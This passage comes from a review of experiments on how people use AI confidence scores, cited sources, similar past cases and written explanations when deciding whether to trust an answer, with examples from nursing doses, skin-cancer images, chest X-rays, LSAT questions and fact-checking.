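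These readings call for different responses. If 85% is the chance that the answer is right, the nurse should check the dose. If it means 85% of the text is accurate, she should look for the bad sentence. If it means the AI has already checked, she may do nothing. Most of the interviewees preferred percentages to labels because percentages seemed more exact, but many also wanted to know what the figure was based on and to see sources they could judge for themselves.

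The researchers then compared designs in an experiment with 5,151 American adults. Each person saw a screenshot of one chatbot answer about caring for a snake plant, a physics calculation or the dose of a blood pressure drug. The answer was either right or wrong. The wrong answer about the drug gave a starting dose of 500 mg twice a day, five times the correct one. Below the answer was one of the following:

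- nothing
- a small label saying that confidence was high or low
- the same label in a more prominent bubble
- a percentage (85% or 30%)
- icons representing sources
- source icons, with wording in the answer that suggested agreement or disagreement among sources

The design made little difference. On a five-point scale, people rated the answer's accuracy at 3.79 with source icons and 3.66 with percentages, which wasn't a statistically significant difference. They trusted the chatbot about 0.15 standard deviations more with source icons or small labels than with percentages, but no design differed significantly from showing nothing. Once the researchers revealed whether the answer was right, the differences in trust between designs disappeared, and people trusted a right answer 1.9 standard deviations more than a wrong one.

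The level of confidence mattered a little more than the way the chatbot showed it. An arbitrary "high confidence" label raised an answer's perceived accuracy as much as being right did. People rated answers marked with high confidence 3.77 for accuracy and those marked with low confidence 3.62, the same ratings they gave to right and wrong answers.

This experiment is good evidence that adding source icons to an answer does little, but it doesn't show what happens when people read the sources. Participants were looking at a picture and couldn't open any source, so the icons failed the condition of access and could affect people only by their presence. The researchers also measured impressions, and participants had no decision to make and nothing to lose by being wrong. Warren and colleagues acknowledge these limits and cite a fact-checking experiment in which people engaged more with evidence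 built into the screen.

### When checking pays

People who leave most links unopened may be lazy, but they may also be right that checking isn't worth the trouble. Checking an answer pays when

chance of error × chance that the check catches it × loss avoided > checking cost.

Suppose acting on a wrong answer would cost the user $100, a check catches 70% of errors, and each check costs $5. At 90% confidence, a check saves 0.1 × 0.7 × $100 = $7 on average, so it is worthwhile. At 95% confidence it saves only $3.50, which is less than it costs. If showing the passage the chatbot relied on cuts the cost of a check to $2, checking is worthwhile at both confidence levels.

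A confidence score helps people decide which answers to check, and an inspectable reason makes each check easier. How useful each one is depends on the other. Suppose a user gets 100 answers at 90% confidence and 100 at 95%, and always follows the better policy. The table shows the total loss avoided, minus the effort of checking.

| | Each check costs 5 | Each check costs 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **User can't see the scores** | 50 (checks all 200) | 650 (checks all 200) |
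| **User sees the scores** | 200 (checks the 100 at 90%) | 650 (checks all 200) |

The scores quadruple the benefit when checking takes a lot of effort, but add nothing when it takes so little that every answer is worth checking. Even with easy checks, the scores would be useful if some answers had 99% confidence, because checking one of those would save only 0.7.

By the same calculation, no realistic confidence score would justify skipping the nurse's check. If a wrong dose means a loss of 10,000, a check saves 7 on average even at 99.9% confidence. A link to the right line of a dosing table can't help her choose which doses to check either, but it can make each check faster.

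The calculation assumes that the scores are calibrated. If answers given at 95% confidence are right only 85% of the time, checking one saves 10.5, and a user who trusts the score will wrongly skip the check. The calculation also assumes that a quick check catches as many errors as a longer one. A quoted passage might leave out the next line, which says to halve the dose for patients with kidney disease. If reading only the quotation catches 30% of errors, not 70%, it saves 1.5 at 95% confidence, which is less than the 2 spent on the check.

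The quotation also has to be genuine. Software can ensure this by copying the text from the page. Onweller and colleagues mention a tool from Anthropic that links each reference to the exact characters in the source document. Some of the people Warren and colleagues interviewed asked for such quotations because they wanted to see which part of an answer came from the source.

In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, people spent about a minute longer on a question when they clicked, and their accuracy was 11 points higher. Even if clicking caused the whole improvement, the extra minute would be worthwhile only to someone who would spend more than about nine minutes to avoid a wrong answer. The participants received a flat payment, so a wrong answer didn't reduce their pay. Their reluctance to click is therefore weak evidence about whether a nurse would click.

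Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, tested whether people respond to the effort and benefits of checking an AI's answer. In five experiments, 731 people had to find which of four exits led out of a maze, with help from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. Some saw only the AI's choice of exit, and others also saw its path drawn on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall, so anyone who traced it could spot the mistake.

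Showing the path reduced overreliance in the largest mazes, 50 squares by 50, but made no difference in small and medium mazes, which people could solve themselves without much effort. Written directions ("left, up, right, up"), which take more work to follow than a drawn path, helped less. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when they could earn more for right ones.

These results support premise 4, that people inspect evidence and use it well, but only where inspection is much easier than doing the task and the outcome matters to them. The mazes were close to ideal for inspection because every wrong answer came with a visible error. People saw no confidence scores in these experiments or in the one by Kim and colleagues, so we can't conclude from them whether people would use scores to choose which answers to check.

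### Which answers a source can verify

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they help people verify the answer. They compare a useful explanation to the solution of a hard puzzle, which may take a long time to find but is quick to check. For a single decision, they consider ease of checking more important than faithfulness, meaning whether the explanation reflects how the AI reached its answer. A path through a maze is just as easy to check if the AI drew it after choosing the exit.

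To support this, Fok and Weld list 29 results from earlier experiments and check whether the person and the AI together did better than either alone. The team did better in all five cases where they judge that the explanation allowed verification. It did not do better in 21 of the other 24. In the remaining three it did, but it also did better when people saw only the AI's answers and confidence scores, without explanations. The results were already known when Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed verification, and that could have influenced their judgement.

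Their examples help show where citations can work. If an AI says that Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights that statement in a trusted biography, the reader doesn't need to check further. If it says that a film review is positive and highlights real praise for the special effects, the reader still has to read the rest of the review, which may call the film terrible.

A check can also show that a reason is bad without showing that the claim is false. If the AI's path runs through a wall, its route is wrong, but another route may lead to the same exit. In the same way, if a cited page doesn't support a claim, the nurse knows she has no evidence for it, but she doesn't know that it is false.

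Comparisons are even harder to check. Fok and Weld imagine a maze with three reachable exits, where the task is to find the nearest. Drawing the path to one exit doesn't show that the others are further away, so they predict that people would need to see the shortest path to each. A parent who asks which of three medicines works best has the same problem. A page showing that one of them works supports that claim, but the parent also needs evidence about the other two.

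## Similar past cases as the reason

When no written source can settle a question, an AI can offer similar past cases as the reason for its confidence. For example, a doctor may need to know whether a patient's mole is a melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. If the hospital has thousands of photographs of moles, with a record of what each one turned out to be, the AI can find the ones most like the patient's and show them to the doctor.

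### From ten neighbours to a percentage

The simplest way to do this is k-nearest neighbours. A neural network turns each photograph into a list of numbers, often about two thousand, which serve as the coordinates of a point. If the network works well, photographs with the same diagnosis end up close together. A program then measures the distance from the new photograph to every labelled one, picks the k nearest, and counts their diagnoses. If k is 10, and nine of the nearest moles were harmless and one was a melanoma, the answer is "harmless" with 90% confidence.

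This confidence depends on the evidence because it is simply the share of similar past cases that were harmless. If two of the nine harmless moles had been melanomas, the confidence would have been 70%.

The count can still be a poor estimate. Ten cases are a small sample, and nine out of ten is compatible with a true share of about 60% to 98%. With 90 harmless moles out of 100 neighbours, the range narrows to between 83% and 94%, but the hundredth-nearest mole may not look much like the new one. The archive may also overrepresent melanomas, since hospitals tend to photograph suspicious moles. If the ratio of melanomas to harmless moles is five times as high in the archive as among this doctor's patients, the odds of a melanoma should be 1 to 45 instead of 1 to 9, and the confidence in "harmless" should be about 98%.

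The count also doesn't reflect how similar the neighbours are to the new photograph. Even a photograph of a coffee stain has ten nearest neighbours, and they might all be harmless moles.

Two methods from 2018 offer some protection against this. A neural network processes an image in layers, and Papernot and McDaniel's *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors* looks for neighbours at each layer. Suppose it finds ten neighbours at each of three layers, and six of the 30 have a diagnosis other than "harmless". The program then takes a separate set of moles with known diagnoses and calculates what share of them had at least six neighbours that disagreed with the true diagnosis. That share is the answer's *credibility*. Six disagreements are not unusual if the credibility is 40%, but if it is 1%, the archive gives the AI very little support for calling this mole harmless.

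*To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier*, by Jiang, Kim and colleagues, introduces a *trust score* that can check the answers of a separate AI. The method first discards the outliers among the past cases with each diagnosis. It then divides the distance from the new case to the nearest past case with any other diagnosis by the distance to the nearest one with the AI's diagnosis. If the nearest harmless mole is 2 units away and the nearest melanoma is 6, the answer "harmless" scores 3 and the answer "melanoma" scores one third. A coffee stain would be far from both and would probably score close to 1. A doctor can use the score to decide which answers to check first, but not to work out how many are wrong, because it isn't a probability.

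Prototype networks compare parts of images. In *This Looks Like That* (2019), Chen, Li and colleagues trained one to recognise birds. For each species, the network learned a set of prototypes, which are typical parts such as a striped wing, and each prototype was tied to a patch of a training photograph. Given a new photograph, the network finds the spot that best matches each prototype, scores the match, and adds up the weighted scores for each species. A person can then see which parts of the new photograph were matched to which training patches.

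### What the cases were, and how the AI did on them

Similar past cases can show a doctor what the diagnoses turned out to be, or how often the AI was right about them. These two kinds of evidence can support opposite conclusions. Suppose the doctor's AI is a separate model that also diagnosed the ten most similar moles when those patients first came in.

| AI's diagnosis at the time | Turned out harmless | Turned out to be a melanoma |
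|---|---|---|
| **Harmless** | 7 | 0 |
| **Melanoma** | 2 | 1 |

The AI now labels the new mole a melanoma. The relevant figure is how often it was right when it gave similar moles that label, which was once in three, although three cases are too few to show much. Only one of the ten similar moles was a melanoma, which makes the AI look wrong, but it was right about eight of the ten, which makes it look reliable. That 80% is misleading here because, like the 80% that mixed familiar and unusual questions, it combines two very different rates. It includes the seven similar moles that the AI labeled harmless, and the AI was right about all of them.

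The doctor can look at photographs of past cases with their diagnoses and decide for herself whether the moles are alike. A figure such as "right on 8 of 10 similar cases" is quicker to read, but it doesn't let her check whether those cases are similar.

### Skin images with and without a visible vote

The largest experiment on similar skin images found no benefit from showing them. In *Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition*, Tschandl, Rinner and colleagues (2020) recruited 302 people from 41 countries, more than half of them dermatologists. Participants diagnosed batches of 28 images, four for each of seven conditions, first alone and then with help from an AI. The AI sometimes showed its probability for each condition and sometimes showed similar images it had found, with their known diagnoses.

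The probabilities raised accuracy from 63.6% to 77.0%, while the similar images didn't raise it. People took 16.5 seconds on average to answer with the images, compared with 4.6 seconds with the probabilities. They enlarged fewer of the images as they went on.

This result is weaker evidence for bare scores than it seems, because the display left out the most useful information about the neighbours, which is how many of the nearest images overall had each condition. It always showed the four nearest images for each of the seven conditions, so people had to compare the new image with up to 28 others and judge which group it resembled most. The network had already done roughly the same job to produce its probabilities. Tschandl and colleagues accept that another design might work better.

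Gassner, Barranco Garcia and colleagues (2023), in *Saliency-Enhanced Content-Based Image Retrieval for Diagnosis Support in Dermatology Consultation*, let doctors see the vote. One dermatologist and eight trainees at a Zurich hospital each diagnosed 100 skin images. After a day's break, they diagnosed the same images again, next to the six most similar images from the archive. These six were chosen regardless of diagnosis, and the colour of each one's frame showed its diagnosis. Average accuracy rose from 62.2% to 84.9%. The doctors corrected 224 wrong diagnoses and changed 20 right ones to wrong ones.

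A program that chose the most common diagnosis among the six images, which the doctors could have done by counting the coloured frames, would have been right 89% of the time. Only two of the nine doctors beat it. No group saw only a count, such as "five of the six nearest cases were harmless", so the experiment doesn't show that looking at the images helped more than the count would have. It also had just nine participants, who were seeing every image for the second time.

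Tschandl and colleagues did find that an AI's probabilities can mislead people. In a follow-up with 155 people, they altered some of the probabilities to favour a random wrong diagnosis. The median participant gained 9.5 percentage points in accuracy with the normal probabilities and lost 6.3 with the altered ones. Experts' accuracy fell too. The researchers did not determine whether an explanation would have protected participants.

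### When the neighbours support a wrong answer

Two experiments suggest that similar images can make an AI's errors easier or harder to notice, depending on how well people know the subject. In both, people saw a photograph with an AI's label and confidence and had to say whether the label was right.

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, had 320 people do this with either everyday images or dog breeds. Some saw only the AI's label and confidence. Others also saw a heatmap highlighting the parts of the image that affected the AI's answer or that stood out most. The rest saw the label, the confidence and the three most similar training photographs that had the same label.

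| What people saw besides the label | Accuracy on everyday images | Accuracy on dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Confidence and a heatmap (three kinds) | 72.1–73.9% | 56.7–61.7% |
| Confidence and three similar photographs | 76.1% | 57.2% |

The three photographs always came from the category the AI had named, so it could find three even when it was wrong. People could catch a mistake only by noticing that the photographs didn't match. This was easy when the AI called a bee-eater a lorikeet, because lorikeets have a distinctive blue and orange pattern. But when the AI confused two nearly identical breeds of dog, the mistake was hard to notice, and three photographs of the wrong breed seemed to confirm its answer.

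The result for dogs looks worse than it would be in normal use, because the researchers had subtly altered a third of the images to fool the AI. They also estimated accuracy on ordinary dog photographs, weighting easy and hard ones by how often each occurs. By that estimate, people shown similar photographs did best, at 82.9%, and were the only group to beat the AI alone, which scored 81.1%.

In the second experiment, the neighbours also produced the AI's answer. *Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy* (Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen, 2022) describes an AI that finds the 20 nearest training photographs, answers with their most common label, and reports the share with that label as its confidence. People saw up to five of the photographs that agreed with the answer. Another version looked for matching parts, such as two similar wings, and drew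 boxes around them. The table shows the results for bird species, with about 60 people in each group. The AI was right on about half of the photographs that people saw. The last column applies the published rates to an AI that is right 85% of the time, which is about how often these AIs were right on ordinary test photographs.

| What people saw besides the label | Accepted right answers | Rejected wrong answers | Accuracy in the experiment | Accuracy if the AI were right 85% of the time |
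|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | 90% | 41% | 65.5% | 83% |
| Confidence and similar photographs | 96% | 33% | 64.8% | 87% |
| Confidence and similar photographs with matching parts marked | 86% | 53% | 69.7% | 81% |

People who saw plain similar photographs accepted more of the AI's answers, right or wrong, including two thirds of its errors. Written explanations had a similar effect in the experiment with the fictional AI Theta. Marking the matching parts of the photographs made people more sceptical of all the answers. This sceptical group was the best at catching errors, but with an AI that is right 85% of the time, it would have done worse than someone who accepted every answer. Each group worked with a different AI and different photographs, so some of the differences between groups may not be due to the kind of explanation they saw.

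For that reason, the results for everyday images in this second experiment are also hard to interpret. People who saw only the AI's confidence were right 81.6% of the time, compared with 75.8% for people who saw similar photographs, the reverse of the 2021 result.

*Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes a more favourable result from Chen and colleagues, who had people predict incomes from census facts and occupations from short biographies. Similar examples improved people's overall performance in both tasks, while highlighting the facts or words that had mattered to the AI didn't improve it in either.

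Doctors seem to get less from a single typical example. In one experiment, 220 American physicians, 132 of them radiologists, each read eight chest X-rays with advice from a simulated AI that was right about six. Some saw a box around the region that supposedly led to the AI's diagnosis. Others saw a typical X-ray of a patient with that diagnosis, for comparison. When the advice was right, physicians with the boxes were correct 92.8% of the time, compared with 85.3% for those with the comparison X-ray. When it was wrong, both groups did badly (23.6% and 26.1% correct), and the difference could easily be due to chance.

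The AI also stated a confidence, which the researchers picked at random between 65% and 94%. When the advice was correct, the boxes had a clear advantage for radiologists only when the stated confidence was low, and for other physicians only when it was high. Nobody saw the confidence without an explanation, so the experiment can't show whether a comparison X-ray is better than a score alone. It does show that one well-chosen example is weak protection against a wrong diagnosis, because a textbook picture of pneumonia looks the same whether or not this patient has pneumonia.

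### Whose idea of similarity?

An AI may treat two cases as alike for reasons that mean nothing to a person. Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen give the example of a photograph of an ibex, a wild goat, that an AI labelled "parachute". The ibex was standing in front of a cloudy blue sky, and the photographs the AI treated as most similar showed parachutes against the same kind of sky. Anyone who saw those photographs would reject the label at once, so inspecting the reason is useful here because people and the AI judge similarity differently.

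It causes more trouble when the person can't tell which similarities matter. The researchers compared two versions of their bird AI. One matched five patches it selected itself, sometimes from the background, and identified 83.3% of the birds. The other had to match parts that bird guides recommend, such as the beak and tail, and identified 81.5%. The first version was slightly more accurate, but a birdwatcher who checked its matches would be looking for the wrong things.

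Boxes marking what the AI has matched can help with this. In the same study, some people saw the same neighbours without the boxes. On birds, accuracy was 69.7% with the boxes and 65.7% without them. On everyday images, where people presumably needed less help comparing photographs, the boxes made no significant difference. But too many comparisons can overwhelm people. In the researchers' preliminary tests, displays with more than ten prototypes were too dense to be useful.

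A defender of similar cases can reply that people don't need to judge similarity if they see a count of outcomes. If nine of the ten moles that the AI groups with a patient's mole were harmless, the doctor doesn't need to see what they have in common, as long as such counts are well calibrated. Developers can test whether they are.

The counts need discrimination too. Grouping moles by the patient's star sign would give well-calibrated counts, but nearly the same count for every mole.

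The reply works, but a doctor who sees only "9 of 10" can't examine the cases behind the confidence. If her patient is 70, she can't notice that all nine harmless moles belonged to people under 30. The Zurich doctors got both the count and the images, which is probably the better design.

### The AI's record on similar cases

A count of how often the AI was right about similar cases doesn't require anyone to judge similarity either. Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Predictions*, tested one with 272 Americans, who guessed whether people in California earned more than $80,000 a year. Participants did ten practice cases and then 40 that earned them a bonus, and they found out after each case whether they were right. The AI was right about 80% of the cases. One group worked without the AI, and the other four saw one of the following:

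- the AI's answer alone
- the answer, after being told that the AI was right 80% of the time overall
- the answer and the AI's confidence in it
- the answer, the AI's overall accuracy, and its accuracy for similar individuals (82.5%, for example)

The researchers produced the last figure by training a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions about a person's characteristics, to predict where the AI would make mistakes. People who end up at the same branch count as similar, and the figure is the share of them that the AI got right. The tree was a fairly weak guide, since it correctly predicted whether the AI was right only 66% of the time.

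The AI was wrong in eight of the 40 cases. The researchers chose the cases so that the AI's confidence and its accuracy on similar cases were both below 80% for four of the errors and both above 80% for the other four. The low figures were a fair warning to people, while the high ones were misleading. The last three columns of the table show the odds that people followed the AI, relative to the odds for people who saw only its answer.

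| What people saw | Average score | AI right | AI wrong, low figure | AI wrong, high figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% | – | – | – |
| Answer only | 79.0% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Answer and overall accuracy | 79.6% | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| Answer and confidence | 82.5% | 2.1 | 0.6 | 2.8 |
| Answer and accuracy on similar cases | 81.5% | 2.2 | 0.6 | 1.9 |

Telling people the AI's overall accuracy hardly helped, as expected, since that figure is the same for every case. Showing people either the AI's confidence or its accuracy on similar cases helped them follow the AI when it was right, and override it when it was wrong and the figure was low. Only the groups shown one of these two figures did significantly better than people without an AI. People shown similar-case accuracy scored 2.5 points higher than those shown only the AI's answer, but with about 50 people per group, a difference that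 small could be due to chance.

The experiment gives no sign that similar-case accuracy is better than a bare confidence score. But it wasn't a good test of this, because the researchers made sure the two figures were always on the same side of 80%, so participants got much the same signal from either one.

*Beyond Confidence Scores* (Gurney, Behzad and colleagues, 2026) draws lessons for doctors from what is apparently the same experiment. It concludes that information about similar cases improved decisions and was "especially valuable when the AI was wrong but confident". The 2025 figures don't support this if the comparison is with people who saw only the AI's answer. When the AI was wrong but confident, people who also saw a high accuracy on similar cases had almost twice the odds of following its mistake. People who saw a high confidence score instead followed it even more often, but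 the difference between those two groups wasn't statistically significant.

The researchers also report that participants made better decisions without feeling that they understood the AI any better. They suggest that participants learned from exposure rather than explanation. This is plausible, since participants got feedback on every case, which many doctors don't.

Participants never saw the similar individuals behind the figure, so it was closer to a bare score than to a reason they could inspect. The census experiment by Zhang and colleagues had also described its confidence score as the AI's record on similar people. An AI could let users look at the individual cases too. An accuracy of 82.5% might mean that the AI was right about 33 similar people and wrong about seven, and the seven errors would be the most useful cases to read. If a chatbot had made seven mistakes on similar doses,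 five of them for children with kidney disease, the nurse would know that 82.5% was too high for her patient.

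## Written reasoning and explanations of doubt

An AI with no source to cite and no archive of past cases can still write out its reasoning. The chatbot might tell the nurse that the usual dose is 10 mg per kilogram and the child weighs 15 kg, so she should give 150 mg. She can check the weight on the child's chart and do the multiplication herself. But she would have to look up the 10 mg per kilogram, and the tidy calculation may make that figure seem better established than it is.

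This calculation is a verdict explanation, and it doesn't show her why the chatbot is only 85% sure. In an uncertainty explanation, the chatbot might say that it is sure of the usual dose but has no information about how well the child's kidneys work, which she may be able to find out in a minute.

### One claim, explained both ways

In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Sun and colleagues (2026) had a small open language model judge claims from fact-checking websites and explain itself in both ways. One claim was that a windmill could spin until it falls apart and never generate as much energy as it took to build. After reading two passages of evidence, the model judged the claim false, with 31% confidence.

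Its verdict explanation attributed the claim to a misquotation. The original text said that a badly placed windmill might never generate as much energy as was used to build it, but that one on a good site could do so in three years or less. The second passage added that making a turbine doesn't take more energy than the turbine produces in its working life.

The uncertainty explanation picked out three phrases from the first passage. One was a headline denying that a professor had said windmills would "never generate" the energy invested in them. The headline contradicted the claim and raised the model's confidence. The other two, "will 'never generate' the energy invested" and "expended to", resembled the claim's wording and lowered the model's confidence.

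The verdict explanation gives readers good grounds for thinking the claim false, but it doesn't explain why the AI is only 31% sure. The uncertainty explanation gives a bad reason. Its words about never generating the energy come from the same headline, which quotes the false claim in order to deny it, and the model apparently counted the quotation as support. Readers who trust this explanation will think the evidence is mixed unless they open the passage, where they can see the mistake and conclude that the confidence should have been much higher.

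### Arguments that people can check

People are good at judging some written arguments. Groups do much better than individuals on maths and logic puzzles that have a provably right answer. In an experiment by Moshman and Geil, 70% to 80% of people solved a logic puzzle after discussing it in small groups, compared with the usual 10% to 20% of people working alone. This could be because the person with the right answer has the best argument, or because the group follows its most confident member.

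Trouche, Sander and Mercier tried to separate these two possibilities in *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups* (2014). They gave 42 students three short problems. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents. The tempting answer is 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20.

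After answering, each student read someone else's argument, with no indication of how sure that person had been. Of the students with a wrong answer who read an argument for the right one, 45% switched to it. No student with the right answer switched after reading an argument for a wrong one. In a second experiment, the least confident people were as likely to change their minds as the most confident.

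The researchers then had adults and ten-year-olds solve problems in groups. The member with the right answer nearly always convinced the others, even when someone else was more confident. Many of the others could then solve new problems of the same kind, so they had evidently understood the argument and not just given in.

For their 2014 experiment, Trouche and colleagues chose problems where arguments were most likely to outweigh confidence. They cite an experiment by Zarnoth and Sniezek in which pairs of people solved easy maths problems. When the more confident person was wrong, 7 of 12 pairs still adopted that person's answer. The wrong arguments in the 2014 experiment came from people who had made honest mistakes, and a language model may be able to write a better case for a wrong answer.

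Cohen and colleagues tested whether people can use an AI's written arguments this well. They gave 80 students ten logic questions from the LSAT, the law school admission test, along with ChatGPT-5's answers. They chose the questions so that six of the answers were right and four were wrong. Each row of the table shows a separate group of 20 students.

| What came with the AI's answer | Agreed when the AI was right | Error recovery | Accuracy |
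|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Probability of each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Explanation by an expert | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Explanation by the AI | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

Students who read ChatGPT-5's explanations did best on every measure, and they were the only group to beat its score of 60%. They accepted more of its right answers and corrected more of its wrong ones, but they still failed to correct more than half of its errors. In the experiment with the fictional AI Theta, by contrast, explanations made people accept more of both its right and wrong answers.

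The advantage in accuracy is too large to be chance. The advantage in error recovery is less certain, with 38 of 80 wrong answers corrected, compared with 28 in the group that saw probabilities. The paper also gives the same test statistic for both results, so one is probably a copying mistake.

This was a poor test of what a good confidence score can do. ChatGPT-5 gave its probabilities when asked, and nobody had calibrated them. It often gave wrong answers very high probabilities, so the students had little reason to doubt those answers.

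The AI's explanations may also have given students more than an argument for its answer, because the researchers had asked it for a sentence or two on how each of the four options related to the question. If students saw all of this, they could compare the AI's answer with the other options, which is the kind of help Fok and Weld think comparisons need. For the expert explanations, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, had instead adapted material from a test-preparation book and written a supporting argument for every option, right or wrong. When the AI was wrong, a student shown the expert explanations could therefore be reading a skilful argument for a wrong answer.

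### Why the same help failed on picture puzzles

Cohen and colleagues got a very different result with puzzles in which people choose which of eight panels completes a grid of shapes. Students working alone solved 24.6% of the puzzles. Four other groups of 20 saw the answers of an AI that was right on six puzzles out of ten. These groups averaged between 53.5% and 60.5%, with no significant differences between them.

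Students who read explanations accepted 84.2% of the AI's right answers and recovered from 16.2% of its errors (13 of 80). Students who saw a probability for each option accepted 75.8% of the right answers and recovered from 37.5% of the errors (30 of 80). The test comparing error recovery across all four groups fell just short of significance (p = 0.055).

A significant difference would have been hard to interpret anyway, because the answers came from different AIs. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a language model from 2025, supplied the answers and explanations for one group. DCNet, a neural network trained on this kind of puzzle, supplied the answers and probabilities for the other. The researchers also chose each group's puzzles separately, so that each AI would be wrong on exactly four, and one AI's errors may have been easier to spot than the other's.

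An experiment with 27 students avoided part of this problem by taking each student through every stage. Students solved a puzzle alone, then saw the AI's answer, and then saw an explanation, either text or a heatmap of the parts of the image that had affected the answer.

| | Accuracy | Confidence in their own answer (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| **Alone** | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| **After seeing the AI's answer** | 49.8% | 3.61 |
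| **After seeing the explanation** | 48.8% | 3.81 |

The AI's answer made students more accurate, but only the explanation made them more confident, and it didn't improve their accuracy. The explanation didn't help them more when the AI was wrong than when it was right, although 27 people are too few to rule out a modest difference.

Students in the larger experiment didn't use all the information in the probabilities they saw. The researchers calculated the score for a program that accepted DCNet's answer whenever its first choice led its second by more than ten percentage points, and otherwise kept the student's answer. The program would have scored 69.5%, nine points more than the students who saw the same probabilities. The researchers set the ten-point threshold before looking at how well the students did. The test was small, with only ten puzzles, but it suggests that a bare score may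 do more good when a program acts on it than when a person does.

The most likely reason explanations helped on the LSAT but not on the puzzles is that readers could easily check the LSAT explanations against the question. For example, someone might argue, "All the ward's nurses are vaccinated. Mira is vaccinated, so she must be one of the ward's nurses." If an AI objects that other people may be vaccinated too, anyone can reread the argument and see that the objection is right. For a picture puzzle, an AI might explain that the shapes turn by 45 degrees from panel to panel while the number of dots grows by one. To verify that, a reader has to inspect each panel of the grid, which is most of the work of solving the puzzle.

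The text about the pictures may also have been worse, because Claude had trouble counting shapes in some of the puzzles, so the researchers told it the relevant numbers. Cohen and colleagues point out that the two tasks also differed in the strength of the AI and the quality of the probabilities, and that their experiments can't separate these causes.

An experiment with X-rays fits the idea that people need a way to check an AI's written explanation. In *Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024), 85 doctors and medical students each judged 80 chest X-rays with help from an AI that was right 70% of the time. The AI's diagnosis came with a written explanation, a heatmap, both or neither. When the AI was wrong, people's accuracy was 7.3 points lower with text alone than with text and a heatmap. The heatmap presumably helped by showing them where to look for what the text described.

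Largely correct explanations could mislead them too. Three radiologists rated how much of each explanation was factually correct. When the AI was wrong but its explanation scored well, people who saw only a text explanation were about 10 percentage points more likely to agree with the AI than people who saw no explanation. An AI can describe a shadow on the lung accurately and still misdiagnose it, so an accurate description is weak evidence that the diagnosis is correct.

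Participants still liked the text explanations best. They also thought the AI with heatmaps was 17% less accurate than the AI with text, although the two were equally accurate. Across all the X-rays, no kind of explanation significantly changed people's accuracy, because the gains on some cases cancelled out the losses on others.

### Arguments that add no facts

Some explanations only restate facts that people can already see. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the tone of such explanations matters. Half of the 320 participants predicted people's incomes from census facts, and the other half predicted whether school students would pass a class. Everyone saw the facts in a table, along with GPT-4o's prediction. Three quarters also saw an explanation that the researchers had told GPT-4o to write in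 a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

Before collecting data, the researchers predicted that more persuasive explanations would make people rely on the AI more and decide less accurately. Accuracy was about the same in every group. People relied on the AI most when the explanation was neutral, and only that group relied on it significantly more than people who saw no explanation. Reliance on the AI was slightly lower with the most persuasive explanation than with the neutral one, perhaps because the most persuasive text tended to be exaggerated and manipulative and didn't convince people.

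People's reliance on the AI rose at least as much when its predictions were wrong as when they were right, which probably explains why accuracy didn't improve. The most persuasive text also slowed people down, even though timing began only after all the text had appeared. In the two groups that read persuasive explanations, 18 and 19 of 80 people did better than the AI, compared with 24 of 80 who saw only its prediction and 25 of 80 who read a neutral explanation. Those differences could be due to chance. The plain explanations raised reliance the most, so the results give developers little reason to think that a plainer style would solve the problem.

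Before 2021, several experiments had found that people made better decisions when an AI explained its answers. But the AI in those experiments was much more accurate than the people, who would have done best by accepting every answer it gave. Bansal and colleagues therefore matched the AI's accuracy to people's in an experiment with 1,626 participants, who judged beer and book reviews or answered LSAT questions. One group saw the AI's answer and a confidence score, and others also saw explanations.

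On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI alone 84%. People who saw the AI's answers and confidence scores were right 89% of the time. When the words behind its verdict were also highlighted, the figure was 88%. Explanations didn't significantly improve accuracy on the other tasks either. They often raised accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong.

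Bansal and colleagues also tried an early kind of uncertainty explanation. When the AI's confidence was low, their program highlighted the evidence for its second choice as well as its first. A reader might see praise for a beer in one colour and a complaint about it in another. As intended, people agreed with the AI less often when it was unsure, but they didn't make significantly better decisions. This may be because the highlights didn't help them work out the right answer.

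### How a program explains its doubt

CLUE, the fact-checking system by Sun and colleagues, goes further and writes out where the evidence agrees and conflicts. Its uncertainty score is the entropy of the probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃ that a language model gives to "supports", "refutes" and "neutral":

u = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + p₃ ln p₃)

Entropy is zero when one verdict has all the probability and about 1.10 when each of the three has a third. Probabilities of 98%, 1% and 1% give 0.11, and probabilities of 50%, 45% and 5% give 0.86.

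An entropy score can't distinguish one kind of doubt from another. A model has an entropy of 0.69 whether it is split evenly between "supports" and "refutes" or between "supports" and "neutral". In the first case it may have found sources that contradict each other, and in the second it may have found too little evidence. A fact-checker would want to know which, in order to decide whether to find out which source is wrong or look for more evidence.

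People can also misread a percentage based on entropy. In the windmill example, the model had three verdicts to choose from, so the most probable one must have had at least a 33% chance, yet the stated confidence was 31%. A natural way to turn the entropy u into a percentage is 1 − u/ln 3. By that formula, a model that assigns its verdict a probability of 70%, and the other two 20% and 10%, would report 27% confidence. Someone who took this as the chance of being right would conclude that the verdict was probably wrong.

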